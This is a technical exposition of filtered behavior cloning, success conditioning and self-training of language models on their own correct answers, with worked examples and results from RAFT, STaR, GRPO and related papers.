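The difference between a critic's estimate and the return of a single run matters most when good and bad decisions occur in the same run. Suppose two recorded runs start in state S and pass through state M. Run 1 earns 10 before M and nothing afterward, while run 2 earns nothing before M and 10 afterward. A policy that followed run 1 to M and run 2 from there would earn 20, although neither recorded run did. Researchers call combining parts of different runs in this way *stitching*.

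Both runs have a return of 10, so a filter on whole runs keeps both or neither. If run 2 had a slightly higher return, the filter could keep only that run, but it would keep the bad opening too.

BAIL filters out the bad ending but not the bad opening. From M onward, the returns are 0 and 10, so it keeps only the good ending. From S onward, both returns are 10 because a bad ending followed run 1's good opening, so BAIL keeps both openings.

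A critic can separate the two openings because it averages the return from M over both runs, which gives 5. The good opening is worth 10 + 5 = 15 and the bad one 0 + 5 = 5, while the average return from S is 10. The good opening therefore has an advantage of 5 and the bad one −5, and the same holds for the two endings. A zero-or-one filter on these advantages keeps only the two good halves.

| What the policy clones | Opening | Ending | Average return |
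|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole runs | Either | Either | 10 |
| Actions near BAIL's envelope | Either | Good | 15 |
| Actions with a positive advantage according to a critic | Good | Good | 20 |

MARWIL estimates each advantage from a single run, so it has the same problem as BAIL with the opening. Peng and colleagues partly avoid this by mixing value estimates from later states into R, which worked somewhat better than plain returns in their experiments.

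Decision Transformer doesn't solve the example either. With a target of 10, both openings fit the data equally well. If the model chooses the good one, it receives 10, and its remaining target falls to 0. At M, the training data pair a target of 0 with the bad ending, so the model chooses that and finishes with 10. A target of 20 would be correct, but no training example has that target at S.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that a policy of this kind comes close to its target return under three conditions:

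- The environment is nearly deterministic. After any action, the chance of an unusual reward or next state is at most some small ε.
- The data cover the target, meaning that from every starting state some recorded runs achieve it.
- The target is consistent from step to step, so that it falls by exactly the reward received.

The stitching example violates the second condition. The first is demanding in long tasks. If the reward per step is at most 1, the bound on the policy's shortfall over H steps includes the term εH². With ε = 0.001 and 10 steps, this term is 0.1, against a maximum total reward of 10. With 1,000 steps, it is 1,000, which equals the maximum total reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

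Setting a target return higher than any in the data can make a policy perform much worse. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested this on a simulated walking robot. With a simpler network than Decision Transformer's, the robot's performance followed the target up to about the best recorded return and then, on the medium-replay data, dropped sharply. Decision Transformer's performance stayed level, apparently because the model can ignore an unfamiliar target. Merging the target and the state into a single input, so that the model could no longer ignore just one of them, made Decision Transformer unreliable too.

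### The cost of throwing data away

Hard filters make training noisier because they leave fewer examples. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, found that a critic typically gives more than half of the recorded actions a negative advantage, and sometimes as many as 90 percent. At 90 percent, a batch of 500 examples leaves about 50 for the policy to learn from. Many of the advantage estimates are also so close to zero that small random errors decide whether an action passes.

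Exponential weights keep more of the data but are hard to set. Grigsby and Qi tried nine reasonable combinations of temperature and scaling on three simulated robots. The combination that scored highest on the walking robot, with 4,509 points, scored lowest on the hopping robot, with 26 points compared with 3,622 for the best combination. In offline learning there is no safe way to find out in advance which combination will work, so they used the zero-or-one filter in their other experiments.

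To get around the shortage of useful examples, the revised program drew examples for the policy in proportion to their last estimated advantage, so that most would pass the filter. It still drew evenly from all the data for the critic, which gave rejected actions another chance to pass the filter. The program could then learn expert-level policies from data in which poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1.

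Nguyen and colleagues instead softened the filter on whole runs. In their scheme, a run with return R has a weight proportional to

f(R) / (f(R) + λ) × exp(−(R* − R) / κ)

where R* is the best return in the data and f(R) measures how common returns near R are. The second factor favors good runs. The first, controlled by λ, keeps a few exceptional runs from dominating. In their example, κ is the gap between R* and the 90th percentile, so the second factor for a run at that percentile is 0.37 times the factor for the best run. Together with a penalty for straying from the data when the target is too high, this improved Decision Transformer's D4RL scores by 8 percent and the simpler network's by 18 percent.

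### When the data are already good

The benchmark data sets contain many bad runs by design. Engineers are less likely to let a real robot move at random, since it could damage itself or its surroundings. For *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), Zhou, Ke and colleagues therefore recorded about 3,000 runs of a robot arm controlled by a hand-written program that usually succeeded. The tasks were to reach a point, slide a heavy glass lid across a table, lift the lid, and place it on a chopping board.

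On this data, filtering by return lowered the average score in every task:

| Task | All runs | Top 90% | Top 70% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.924 | 0.899 | | |
| Slide | 0.681 | 0.659 | | |
| Lift | 0.823 | 0.784 | | |
| Pick and place | 0.818 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.723 |

None of these differences is large compared with the variation between test runs, but they are all in the same direction. In the first three tasks, 90 percent of the recorded runs already scored above 0.75, so the filter removed useful examples but few mistakes.

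Choosing among individual actions worked better on two of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tested *implicit Q-learning*, which estimates values from recorded actions only and then clones those actions with exponential advantage weights. It scored 0.767 on sliding and 0.880 on lifting, significantly better than cloning all the runs. On pick-and-place it scored at best 0.60, clearly worse than cloning. Oddly, it scored 0.84 on that task after training on the sliding and lifting runs, rescored for the new goal. The researchers noticed that it had learned a better grasp from those runs.

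In 2022, Aviral Kumar and colleagues analyzed when offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning. One case is a long task with a few *critical states*, where only a few actions lead to success, while almost any action works elsewhere. Value estimates can show which decisions matter, whereas cloning treats them all alike. Another case is a robot that has to start from states different from those in its data. Zhou and colleagues see their results as support for both ideas. In the lid tasks, for example, the grasp is a critical moment. But pick-and-place requires the same grasp, and cloning won there, so critical states are only a rough guide to which method will do better.

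They tested the second case by deleting every sliding run that started in the center of the table and then starting the robot there. Cloning's score fell from 0.791 to 0.764, while implicit Q-learning scored 0.811 with or without the deleted runs.

### Later comparisons

Programming details account for part of the difference in scores between published methods. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed 20 such details while leaving the basic methods alone. The total score of critic-regularized regression on D4RL's walking and running tasks rose from 525 to 702, slightly above implicit Q-learning's 692. The most important changes were taking the lower of two value estimates and rescaling the signals inside the networks. Conservative Q-learning improved from 699 to 732. Small leads in the earlier comparisons are therefore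 weak evidence that one kind of filter is better than another.

Later work also combines coarse filters with other methods. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) discarded every run whose average reward was below the data set's mean. They trained three established offline methods, including implicit Q-learning, on the remaining runs and report better results than with all the data. Bad runs were easy to recognize because the data mixed random, mediocre and expert runs. If the runs were closer in quality, the same filter could remove a poor run whose good half was needed for stitching.

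The robot-folding entry in *Learning to Fold* (2026) uses advantage weights much as Grigsby and Qi do, drawing good moments more often. This saves computing time because the program seldom has to load and decode images from bad moments. But the same network also predicts whether an attempt will succeed, and training on a sample skewed toward good moments would make those predictions too optimistic. The team corrected for this by giving rarely drawn moments more weight when training the predictions, while the part that chooses actions still learned mostly from the best moments.

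## What the four methods have in common, and what imitating success optimizes

All four methods train the next policy on the more successful parts of what a system has already done. They differ in what they select, how strongly they favor the best, where their data come from, and how they tell good from bad.

| Method | What it selects | Weights | Data | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
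| Cross-entropy method, on parameters | Complete settings of a policy | Zero or one | New each round | Total reward |
| Cross-entropy method, on actions | Whole runs, or actions in one state | Zero or one | New each round | Reward of the run, or from that state on |
| Reward-weighted regression | Single actions, or whole movements in PoWER | Graded | New, with some reuse | Reward or return |
| Expert iteration | Single moves | One best move, or graded by visit counts | New positions | Tree search, usually with a learned value |
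| Filtered cloning by return | Whole runs | Zero or one | Recorded | Returns in the records |
| Filtered cloning by advantage | Single actions | Either kind | Recorded | A learned value |

A search or a learned value function compares actions taken in the same state, whereas a ranking of whole runs can't combine the good half of one run with the good half of another. But the simplest version of this ranking, which keeps the successful runs and trains the policy to imitate them, has an exact theory.

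### The success-conditioned policy

Suppose every run ends in success or failure, and the training set contains only the successes. With enough data, behavior cloning gives each action the share it had among the successful runs that passed through that state. Russo calls this *success conditioning*. Bayes' rule gives the result:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) ÷ P(success | s)

The first factor is the action's old probability. The second is the success rate after taking the action, Q(s, a), and the divisor is the average success rate from that state, V(s). This is the update from the three-action example, now for every state:

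new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) × Q(s, a) ÷ V(s)

Imitating successful runs requires no explicit estimate of Q or V, because counting successes estimates them implicitly. Every action in a successful run gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. With enough runs, this does no harm. If the choice in some state doesn't affect the outcome, each action is as common among the successful runs as among all runs, so its probability doesn't change.

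The formula also limits how fast an action can spread. No success rate exceeds 1, so one round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. Suppose an action that always works starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while every other action works half the time. Its odds double each round, and it needs 14 rounds to become the most common choice.

The theory applies to any loop that keeps successful runs and trains a policy flexible enough to match them. Reward-weighted regression with plain positive returns makes the same update, with expected return in place of the success rate. The theory also applies to the cross-entropy method on actions and to cloning the top tenth of recorded runs, if "success" means reaching the threshold. When the cross-entropy method searches over parameters, each parameter setting counts as one action, but fitting a bell curve to the elite set only approximates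 the formula.

Exponential weights and learned values fit the theory less closely. For example, given exact values for the three actions A, B and C, a filter that keeps only better-than-average actions would switch to C at once. Expert iteration is furthest from the theory, since its search can recommend a move that the network would never have played.

The theory also assumes one fixed definition of success. Some methods instead label each run with the outcome it reached and imitate the run as an example of how to reach that outcome. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this does not necessarily improve the policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

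### A limit on change that nobody sets

Trust-region methods look for the best policy within a set distance of the current one. They need the limit because their estimates come from the current policy's behavior and become less reliable as the policy moves away from it. Relative Entropy Policy Search, from the robotics work, is one example. Russo proved that success conditioning solves a problem of this kind exactly, although nobody chooses the limit. It measures distance by the *chi-squared divergence*:

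χ² = Σ old π(a) × (new π(a) ÷ old π(a) − 1)²

This is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. The limit comes from the data, through a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*:

I = Σ old π(a) × (Q(a) ÷ V − 1)²

This is the average squared relative difference between an action's success rate and the policy's overall rate. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action or if the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

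Suppose the system uses the new policy for one action and the old policy from then on. Its gain relative to V is the average, over actions, of the relative change in each action's probability times that action's relative advantage, Q ÷ V − 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is highest for a given amount of squared change when the changes are proportional to the advantages. Success conditioning makes each relative change equal to the relative advantage, by the formula above. The relative one-step gain, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are therefore the same number in every state.

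The three-action example confirms this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Success rate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Success rate ÷ average of 0.40, minus 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
| New probability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| New ÷ old probability, minus 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.25 |

The third and fifth rows are identical. Their average square under the old policy is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5625 = 0.4375. The success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.575, which is also a relative gain of 0.4375.

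In longer tasks the total gain can be larger, because the later actions improve as well. Suppose a task requires two correct choices in a row, a wrong choice ends the run, and the policy gets each choice right half the time, so it succeeds in a quarter of its runs. The action-influence is 1 at each step, so improving only the first choice would double the success rate. But every successful run contains two correct choices, so a policy cloned from the successful runs always succeeds, quadrupling the success rate.

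The chi-squared measure is especially strict about making rare actions more likely. If an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1, a policy can raise it to about 1 percent. Under a Kullback-Leibler limit of the same size, the type used in Relative Entropy Policy Search, it could reach almost 16 percent. Russo describes the method as cautious, but it is less so about dropping actions than about trying new ones, because removing an action altogether uses up fairly little of the chi-squared limit.

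### When imitation changes almost nothing

This caution can make progress extremely slow. In Russo's example, a policy picks evenly between two actions with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. After one round it picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. The best possible rate is 0.505, so the round closes 1 percent of the gap. The action-influence is only 0.0001. The better action needs 148 rounds to reach a probability of 95 percent, whereas a learner with accurate estimates of the two rates would switch to it immediately.

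Russo sees an advantage in this kind of failure because a developer can detect it without collecting or scoring new attempts. The developer calculates the chi-squared change between the old and new policies on successful runs held out from training. A small change means the policy has improved little.

The identity assumes exact averages, but random sampling error in small batches also changes the policy. With 1,000 successes in the two-action problem, the random error in each action's share is about 1.6 percentage points, three times the half-point shift the method should produce. This noise would raise the average measured change to about 0.0011, eleven times the true action-influence. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

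### One gradient step and many

In the batch of 1,000 attempts with 400 successes, imitation's first step points in the same direction as REINFORCE's. For each attempt, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action by the reward, then averages over all 1,000 attempts. Failures have zero reward, so only the 400 successes contribute. Imitation adds up the same 400 gradients but divides by 400, which makes its step 2.5 times as long. A smaller step size would remove this difference.

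The second step is different, because the policy has changed and the samples haven't. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training on samples from some other policy q in place of the current policy π. Without a correction, this has the same effect on the gradient as replacing each reward R by

R × q ÷ π

They were studying answers that a model produces with the help of hints, but the formula also applies to old samples. Once imitation has moved the policy to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the effective reward is 0.2 × 0.50/0.25 = 0.4 for A, 0.4 × 0.30/0.30 = 0.4 for B, and 0.9 × 0.20/0.45 = 0.4 for C. Because the three rewards are equal, more training on this batch no longer changes the policy. REINFORCE with fresh attempts from the same policy would continue to favor C.

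*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) describes the two procedures as partial and complete versions of the same update. The update reweights the old policy's runs by their returns to define a target, then trains the policy toward it. Taking one gradient step gives REINFORCE, while training to convergence gives a different algorithm, which Le Roux had earlier named "Iterative PoWER" after the robotics method. With exact averages, stopping partway still improves the policy, because any policy closer to the target than the old one was, by a suitable Kullback-Leibler measure, has a higher expected return.

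Training for many steps on one batch makes sense when collecting and scoring attempts takes a lot of time or compute. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that leaving out the failures keeps this training stable because it avoids the problem with negative weights.

The difference in scale matters when one policy answers many questions. If a program pools the successes from all of them, the easy questions supply most of the examples, and the first step is a REINFORCE step on the average success rate. If it averages over each question's successes separately, it divides each question's gradient by its success rate. This multiplies the gradient by 20 for a question with a success rate of 5 percent, and by 1.25 for one with a success rate of 80 percent. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the second procedure approximately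 maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate.

They see no general reason to prefer the logarithm, since a policy that always answers correctly is best by either measure. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm because it emphasizes hard questions more, and reports better results than standard methods in every setting tested.

### The reward chooses what the policy imitates

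Such training is closer to reinforcement learning than the label "only imitation" suggests. It uses the ordinary imitation loss, but the reward decides which examples enter that loss, and the first step on each batch is the same as a policy-gradient step. A single round is mild because it allows only a small change to the policy, but after many rounds the total change is no longer small.

For a single decision, k rounds of imitating successes multiply each action's starting probability by its success rate to the power k, before rescaling. In the three-action example, C starts less than half as likely as A, but after 20 rounds it is more than 4 trillion times as likely. One round of exponential weighting would produce the same policy, with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward and a temperature of 1/20. Repeated imitation of successes can therefore optimize as hard as the methods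 that look more aggressive.

Imitating success also optimizes whatever the scorer accepts. If the scorer accepts some bad runs, Q in the formula becomes the rate at which it accepts runs that include a given action, and actions that exploit its mistakes become more common.

### Thresholds as stand-ins for the reward

Many tasks give a graded reward, which has to become a yes or a no before anyone can select successes. One faithful way is to toss a weighted coin, so that a run with a reward of 0.7 counts as a success 70 percent of the time. The average success rate then equals the average reward, and all the guarantees carry over. In practice people usually set a threshold instead and keep the runs above it. Russo treats the threshold as a *proxy reward*, which may differ from the real one, and derives its effect on the one-step gain:

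gain with the proxy ÷ gain with the true reward = √(proxy's action-influence ÷ true action-influence) × correlation

The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two rewards. A proxy can therefore outperform the true reward by separating the actions more sharply, as long as it ranks them roughly correctly.

Russo's example has 100 actions, which the old policy picks equally often. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but tend to give rewards near 0 or 1. The last averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. In the original, the 99 differ somewhat in how extreme they are. Giving them all the middle shape makes the arithmetic easy:

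| What counts as a success | Chance for each of the 99 | Chance for the best action | New probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin weighted by the reward | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| Reward above 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 3.0% |
| Reward above 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.7% |
| Reward above 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The best action starts with a probability of 1 percent. A threshold of 0.80 raises that probability more than the true reward does, because the best action nearly always passes and the others usually don't. At 0.98, the volatile actions pass more often than the best action, so the best action loses probability and the average reward falls. The same effect makes the cross-entropy method favor high quantiles.

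*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a starker case. One action always yields a reward of 1, and a gamble yields 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data contain both equally often, along with a third action that never yields exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third gambled. A policy cloned from those runs averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, whereas always taking the safe action would earn 1. More data of the same kind would not change these proportions.

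New attempts would help in this case, but recorded data can't supply them. Selecting again from the cloned policy's own runs would cut the gamble's share from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth, because the safe action reaches 1 more reliably.

A sharper criterion can lead to a worse policy even without favoring gambles, if the policy can't choose its actions in each state independently. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a four-room maze with a policy that shared its parameters across all states. Raising the expected returns to a higher power before using them as weights sped up learning at first, but the policy could end up worse than with plain returns. Gradually lowering the power to 1 kept the early speed and still led to the best policy.

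### Luck and skill in longer runs

The 400 successful attempts in the three-action example have a success rate of 100 percent by construction, but the policy that imitates them succeeds only 57.5 percent of the time because it can't reproduce the chance involved in their success. A formula from Ghosh and colleagues separates the effect of chance from the effect of choosing better actions. Reweighting whole runs by their return raises the average return by a fraction equal to the variance of the returns divided by their squared mean. Here that fraction is 0.24/0.16 = 1.5, which raises the average from 0.40 to 1. Differences between the actions account for only 0.4375 of the 1.5, and the remaining 1.0625 comes from chance, which no policy can reproduce.

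Luck of this kind doesn't reverse the improvement as long as the success criterion is the real goal and the averages are exact, but it distorts how often each state appears in the training data. Suppose chance sends half of all runs into an easy state, with a success rate of 0.9, and half into a hard one, with a rate of 0.1. Only a tenth of the successful runs, which the new policy is trained on, went through the hard state, but the new policy will still face that state half the time.

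Russo bounds the damage. If the trained policy falls short of perfect imitation by an excess loss of Δ, its success rate differs from the ideal one by at most

√(M × Δ ÷ 2)

where M is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the successful runs did. In the example, M is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the same training error could cost more than twice as much as it would without the mismatch.

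Paster and colleagues proved a related condition for policies that take a target outcome as input, such as Decision Transformer. Imitating the runs that reached an outcome reliably reproduces it only if knowing the outcome gives no information about the environment's random events. Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs by the behavior they show, averages the returns in each group, and uses that average as the label. They tested it on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, with a reward of 1 for creating a tile worth 128. At its best target setting, Decision Transformer reached the tile in 57 percent of games, compared with 81 percent for ESPER. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve Decision Transformer's results. Most standard tests use simulators with little or no randomness, so the problem had gone unnoticed.

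Text generation has no such randomness either. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. The only randomness is in the model's own choices, which training can copy, so M is 1 for any one prompt. Across a mixture of prompts, though, the easy ones supply more than their share of the successes unless the training set balances them. Conversations also have randomness in the environment, because the other person's replies vary.

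### How far repetition can go

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning eventually finds the best policy. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) proved that it finds the best policy among those that use only actions in the first policy's support. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact averages, and some chance of reward from every state at the start. The 2021 theorem on reward-weighted regression had already covered the same update under somewhat different conditions, but it didn't establish how many rounds the process needs.

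For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy comes within ε of the best reward after at most

log[(1 − D) ÷ (D × ε)] ÷ log E

rounds, where D is the starting probability of the best action and E is its reward divided by that of the second-best. In the three-action example, D is 0.2 and E is 2.25. The formula promises a success rate within 0.01 of the maximum after 8 rounds, and the process actually takes 6. For the near-tie between 0.495 and 0.505, getting within 0.0001 takes 230 rounds, against a promise of 461.

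Tasks with many steps are harder because an action's value changes as later choices improve. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between a safe opening, which succeeds half the time, and a risky one, which leads to a second choice. There, the good action succeeds 90 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, but the policy initially picks the good one only 10 percent of the time. The risky opening therefore succeeds in 27 percent of runs at first, and the probability of choosing it falls from 50 to 32 percent in two rounds. By then the second choice has improved enough to make the risky opening the better one, and its probability rises back above 50 percent in round four. With a small batch, the risky opening could have disappeared before its value became apparent.

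For discounted tasks, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value is at most proportional to 1/ε^p, where the exponent p depends on the task and can be very large. With a discount of 0.9 per step, and a best first action worth 0.5 in the least promising state, p is about 98. Under this bound, coming within 0.1 of the best value could take more than 10^98 rounds. The bound is a poor guide to practice, since typical tasks may need far fewer. Standard value-based methods have far better guarantees, with a number of rounds that grows only with log(1/ε).

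Later policies stay restricted to the first policy's support however many rounds one runs. In practice, a very small probability can be as much of an obstacle as zero probability. If a policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about 90 percent of batches of 1,000 attempts contain no success, and the program has nothing to imitate. Davis and Recht note that sophisticated policy-gradient methods can't get around this either when neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

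Something else has to supply the missing successes. In expert iteration, the search supplies them by trying moves to which the network assigns low probability. Hints can supply them for a language model, but they change what the training rewards. In an example from Kim and Barke, a model finds one correct answer 1 percent of the time and another 4 percent. With a hint, it finds them 10 and 2 percent of the time, which more than doubles the success rate. But training on the hinted answers without a correction acts as if the first had a reward of 10 and the second 0.5, although the scorer gave both a reward of 1.

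## Language models trained on their own correct answers

To run this loop on a language model, a developer needs little more than a list of problems and their answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with the known answer, and the developer trains the model on the solutions that pass. The state is again the prompt and the text so far, each token is an action, and a complete response is a trajectory. The reward comes from a *verifier*, usually as a single yes or no at the end of the response.

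### The early methods

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs questions with known answers but no worked solutions. *EpiCaR* (2026) breaks each round into four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
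3. For each question the model got wrong, the program puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. The developer trains the model on both sets of solutions.

STaR writes only one response per question, always choosing the most probable next token (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*). If that response is wrong, there is no other to select, so STaR has to give the model the correct answer as a hint to get a successful one. But hints can also produce bad training examples. In preliminary experiments, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*) found that models often wrote faulty reasoning and then gave the supplied answer anyway. STaR also needs a model with some initial ability. It failed even on arithmetic with GPT-2,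 a small model from 2019.

To align models with human preferences, Dong and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt in *RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning, 2023), scored them with a reward function, and trained the model on the best response to each prompt. Other researchers applied the same procedure to mathematics, but kept every correct response, and called it *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*.

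That name comes from statistics, and Yao and colleagues explain the connection. Let x be the problem, y the model's reasoning and z the correct answer. In expectation-maximization, the procedure behind reward-weighted regression, the reasoning now takes the place of the unobserved action, and the distribution to imitate is

Q(y) = P(y | x) × P(z | x, y) ÷ P(z | x)

Here the reward is the probability of reaching the correct answer. Summing over all possible reasoning is infeasible, so the program samples reasoning from the model and accepts each sample with probability P(z | x, y), a technique called rejection sampling. The final answer hardly varies once the reasoning is written, so this probability is close to 0 or 1, and rejection sampling amounts to keeping the correct samples for the model to imitate.

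In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh and colleagues explicitly based their method, ReST-EM, on this theory. It improved mathematical problem solving and programming with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. It did not make the model worse at other tasks, though it could overfit.

Xiong and colleagues cite the 2017 Hex paper as a source of RAFT, and Yao and colleagues also trace RAFT to expert iteration. The language-model version is often still called expert iteration, but its "expert" is only the model plus a filter. If a model solves a problem 30 percent of the time, four attempts will include at least one correct solution 76 percent of the time, so the model can often imitate a solution that is better than its average attempt.

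### In a current training pipeline

Developers now combine training on a model's own correct answers with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model that reasons about images for robots, puts this training between two reinforcement-learning stages. The first stage teaches the model to reason at length. The model then writes four solutions to each question in a large pool. Tencent keeps a solution only if its answer scores above a threshold and a second language model judges its reasoning coherent and grounded in the image. The selection also favors questions on which the surviving solutions agree. About a million examples remain.

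The developers retrained the original pretrained model on these examples, because continuing from the reinforcement-learning model would have carried over its narrow range of outputs. STaR also went back to the original model in every round. The developers needed only one pass, which they followed with a second reinforcement-learning stage. The report calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning, so the filter turns the first stage's results into cheap training data.

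### How close imitation comes to reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues measured how much a model loses by learning only from its correct answers. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems. They tuned each method's settings separately and measured accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 responses per problem.

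The rival methods include PPO, a policy-gradient method that also trains a critic to estimate values, and GRPO. Instead of training a critic, GRPO samples several responses to each prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the better-than-average responses more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how much each token's probability can change.

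| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct responses | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with importance weights and a cap) | Correct responses | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, plain RAFT achieved 88 percent of GRPO's improvement, and RAFT++ achieved almost all of it. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down as its responses became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

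REINFORCE performed poorly on LLaMA even though it learns from failures as well as successes. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on that model. Dropping prompts on which all four responses were wrong gave the biggest improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation added little.

With rewards of 1 and −1, when all four responses to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE makes each of them less likely but has no correct response to make more likely. In GRPO, all four rewards equal the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because it implicitly filters out such prompts. A version of REINFORCE that drops both the all-wrong and the all-correct prompts scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on LLaMA, level with GRPO.

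One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's average from the rewards also means that all-wrong prompts contribute nothing to the update, yet REINFORCE did no better with only that change, and the model drifted further from its starting point. Dropping such prompts clearly helped, but it may not fully explain why GRPO works.

### What wrong answers add

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on its correct responses and another only on its wrong ones, to make those less likely. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with eight responses per problem.

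They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all if someone has the patience to check 256 attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
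| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model that never trained on a correct answer came within a point of GRPO on single attempts. It also kept its ability to solve problems when given many attempts, while the model trained only on correct answers lost some of that ability. The AIME figures at pass@256 are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 43.3% and 53.3% is three problems.

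A model can learn what to do from wrong answers alone, because probability taken from one token has to go to others. Suppose the model is about to write a number and gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.2. It writes 6, and the answer turns out to be wrong. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the update lowers the raw score of 6 by an amount proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the same scale, it raises the score of 7 by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and that of 2 by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the alternatives the model already considered more likely gain more. The score of a token with a probability of 0.99, such as an ordinary word in a wrong solution, barely changes, because 0.99 × 0.01 is about 0.01.

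Training on a correct response reverses the signs of the changes in probability. If the model writes 7 and succeeds, training raises the probability of 7 and lowers the probabilities of 6 and 2, even if 2 would have led to another correct solution.

Negative weights are too dangerous to use when fitting a fixed batch, but fresh sampling limits the danger. The model seldom samples a wrong response that has become rare, and once it stops making a mistake, training no longer pushes down that mistake's probability.

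This method relies on the model's second choices being good, so a model whose alternatives were mostly nonsense would gain less from it. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which already have strong mathematical skills, and they recommend their weighted version for models of that kind. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes from experiments on several models that training needs both correct examples, which sharpen good reasoning, and wrong ones, which encourage exploration.

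Xiong and colleagues' finding that prompts with only wrong responses harm training is compatible with this. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, also train only on wrong responses, but multiply the update for each prompt by the share of its responses that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, the 12 failures count at a quarter of full strength, and if none passed, they don't count at all. This worked better than weighting all prompts equally, including on benchmarks outside the training data. So wrong answers seem to be most useful on problems that the model can sometimes solve, where the probability taken from them can move to correct answers.

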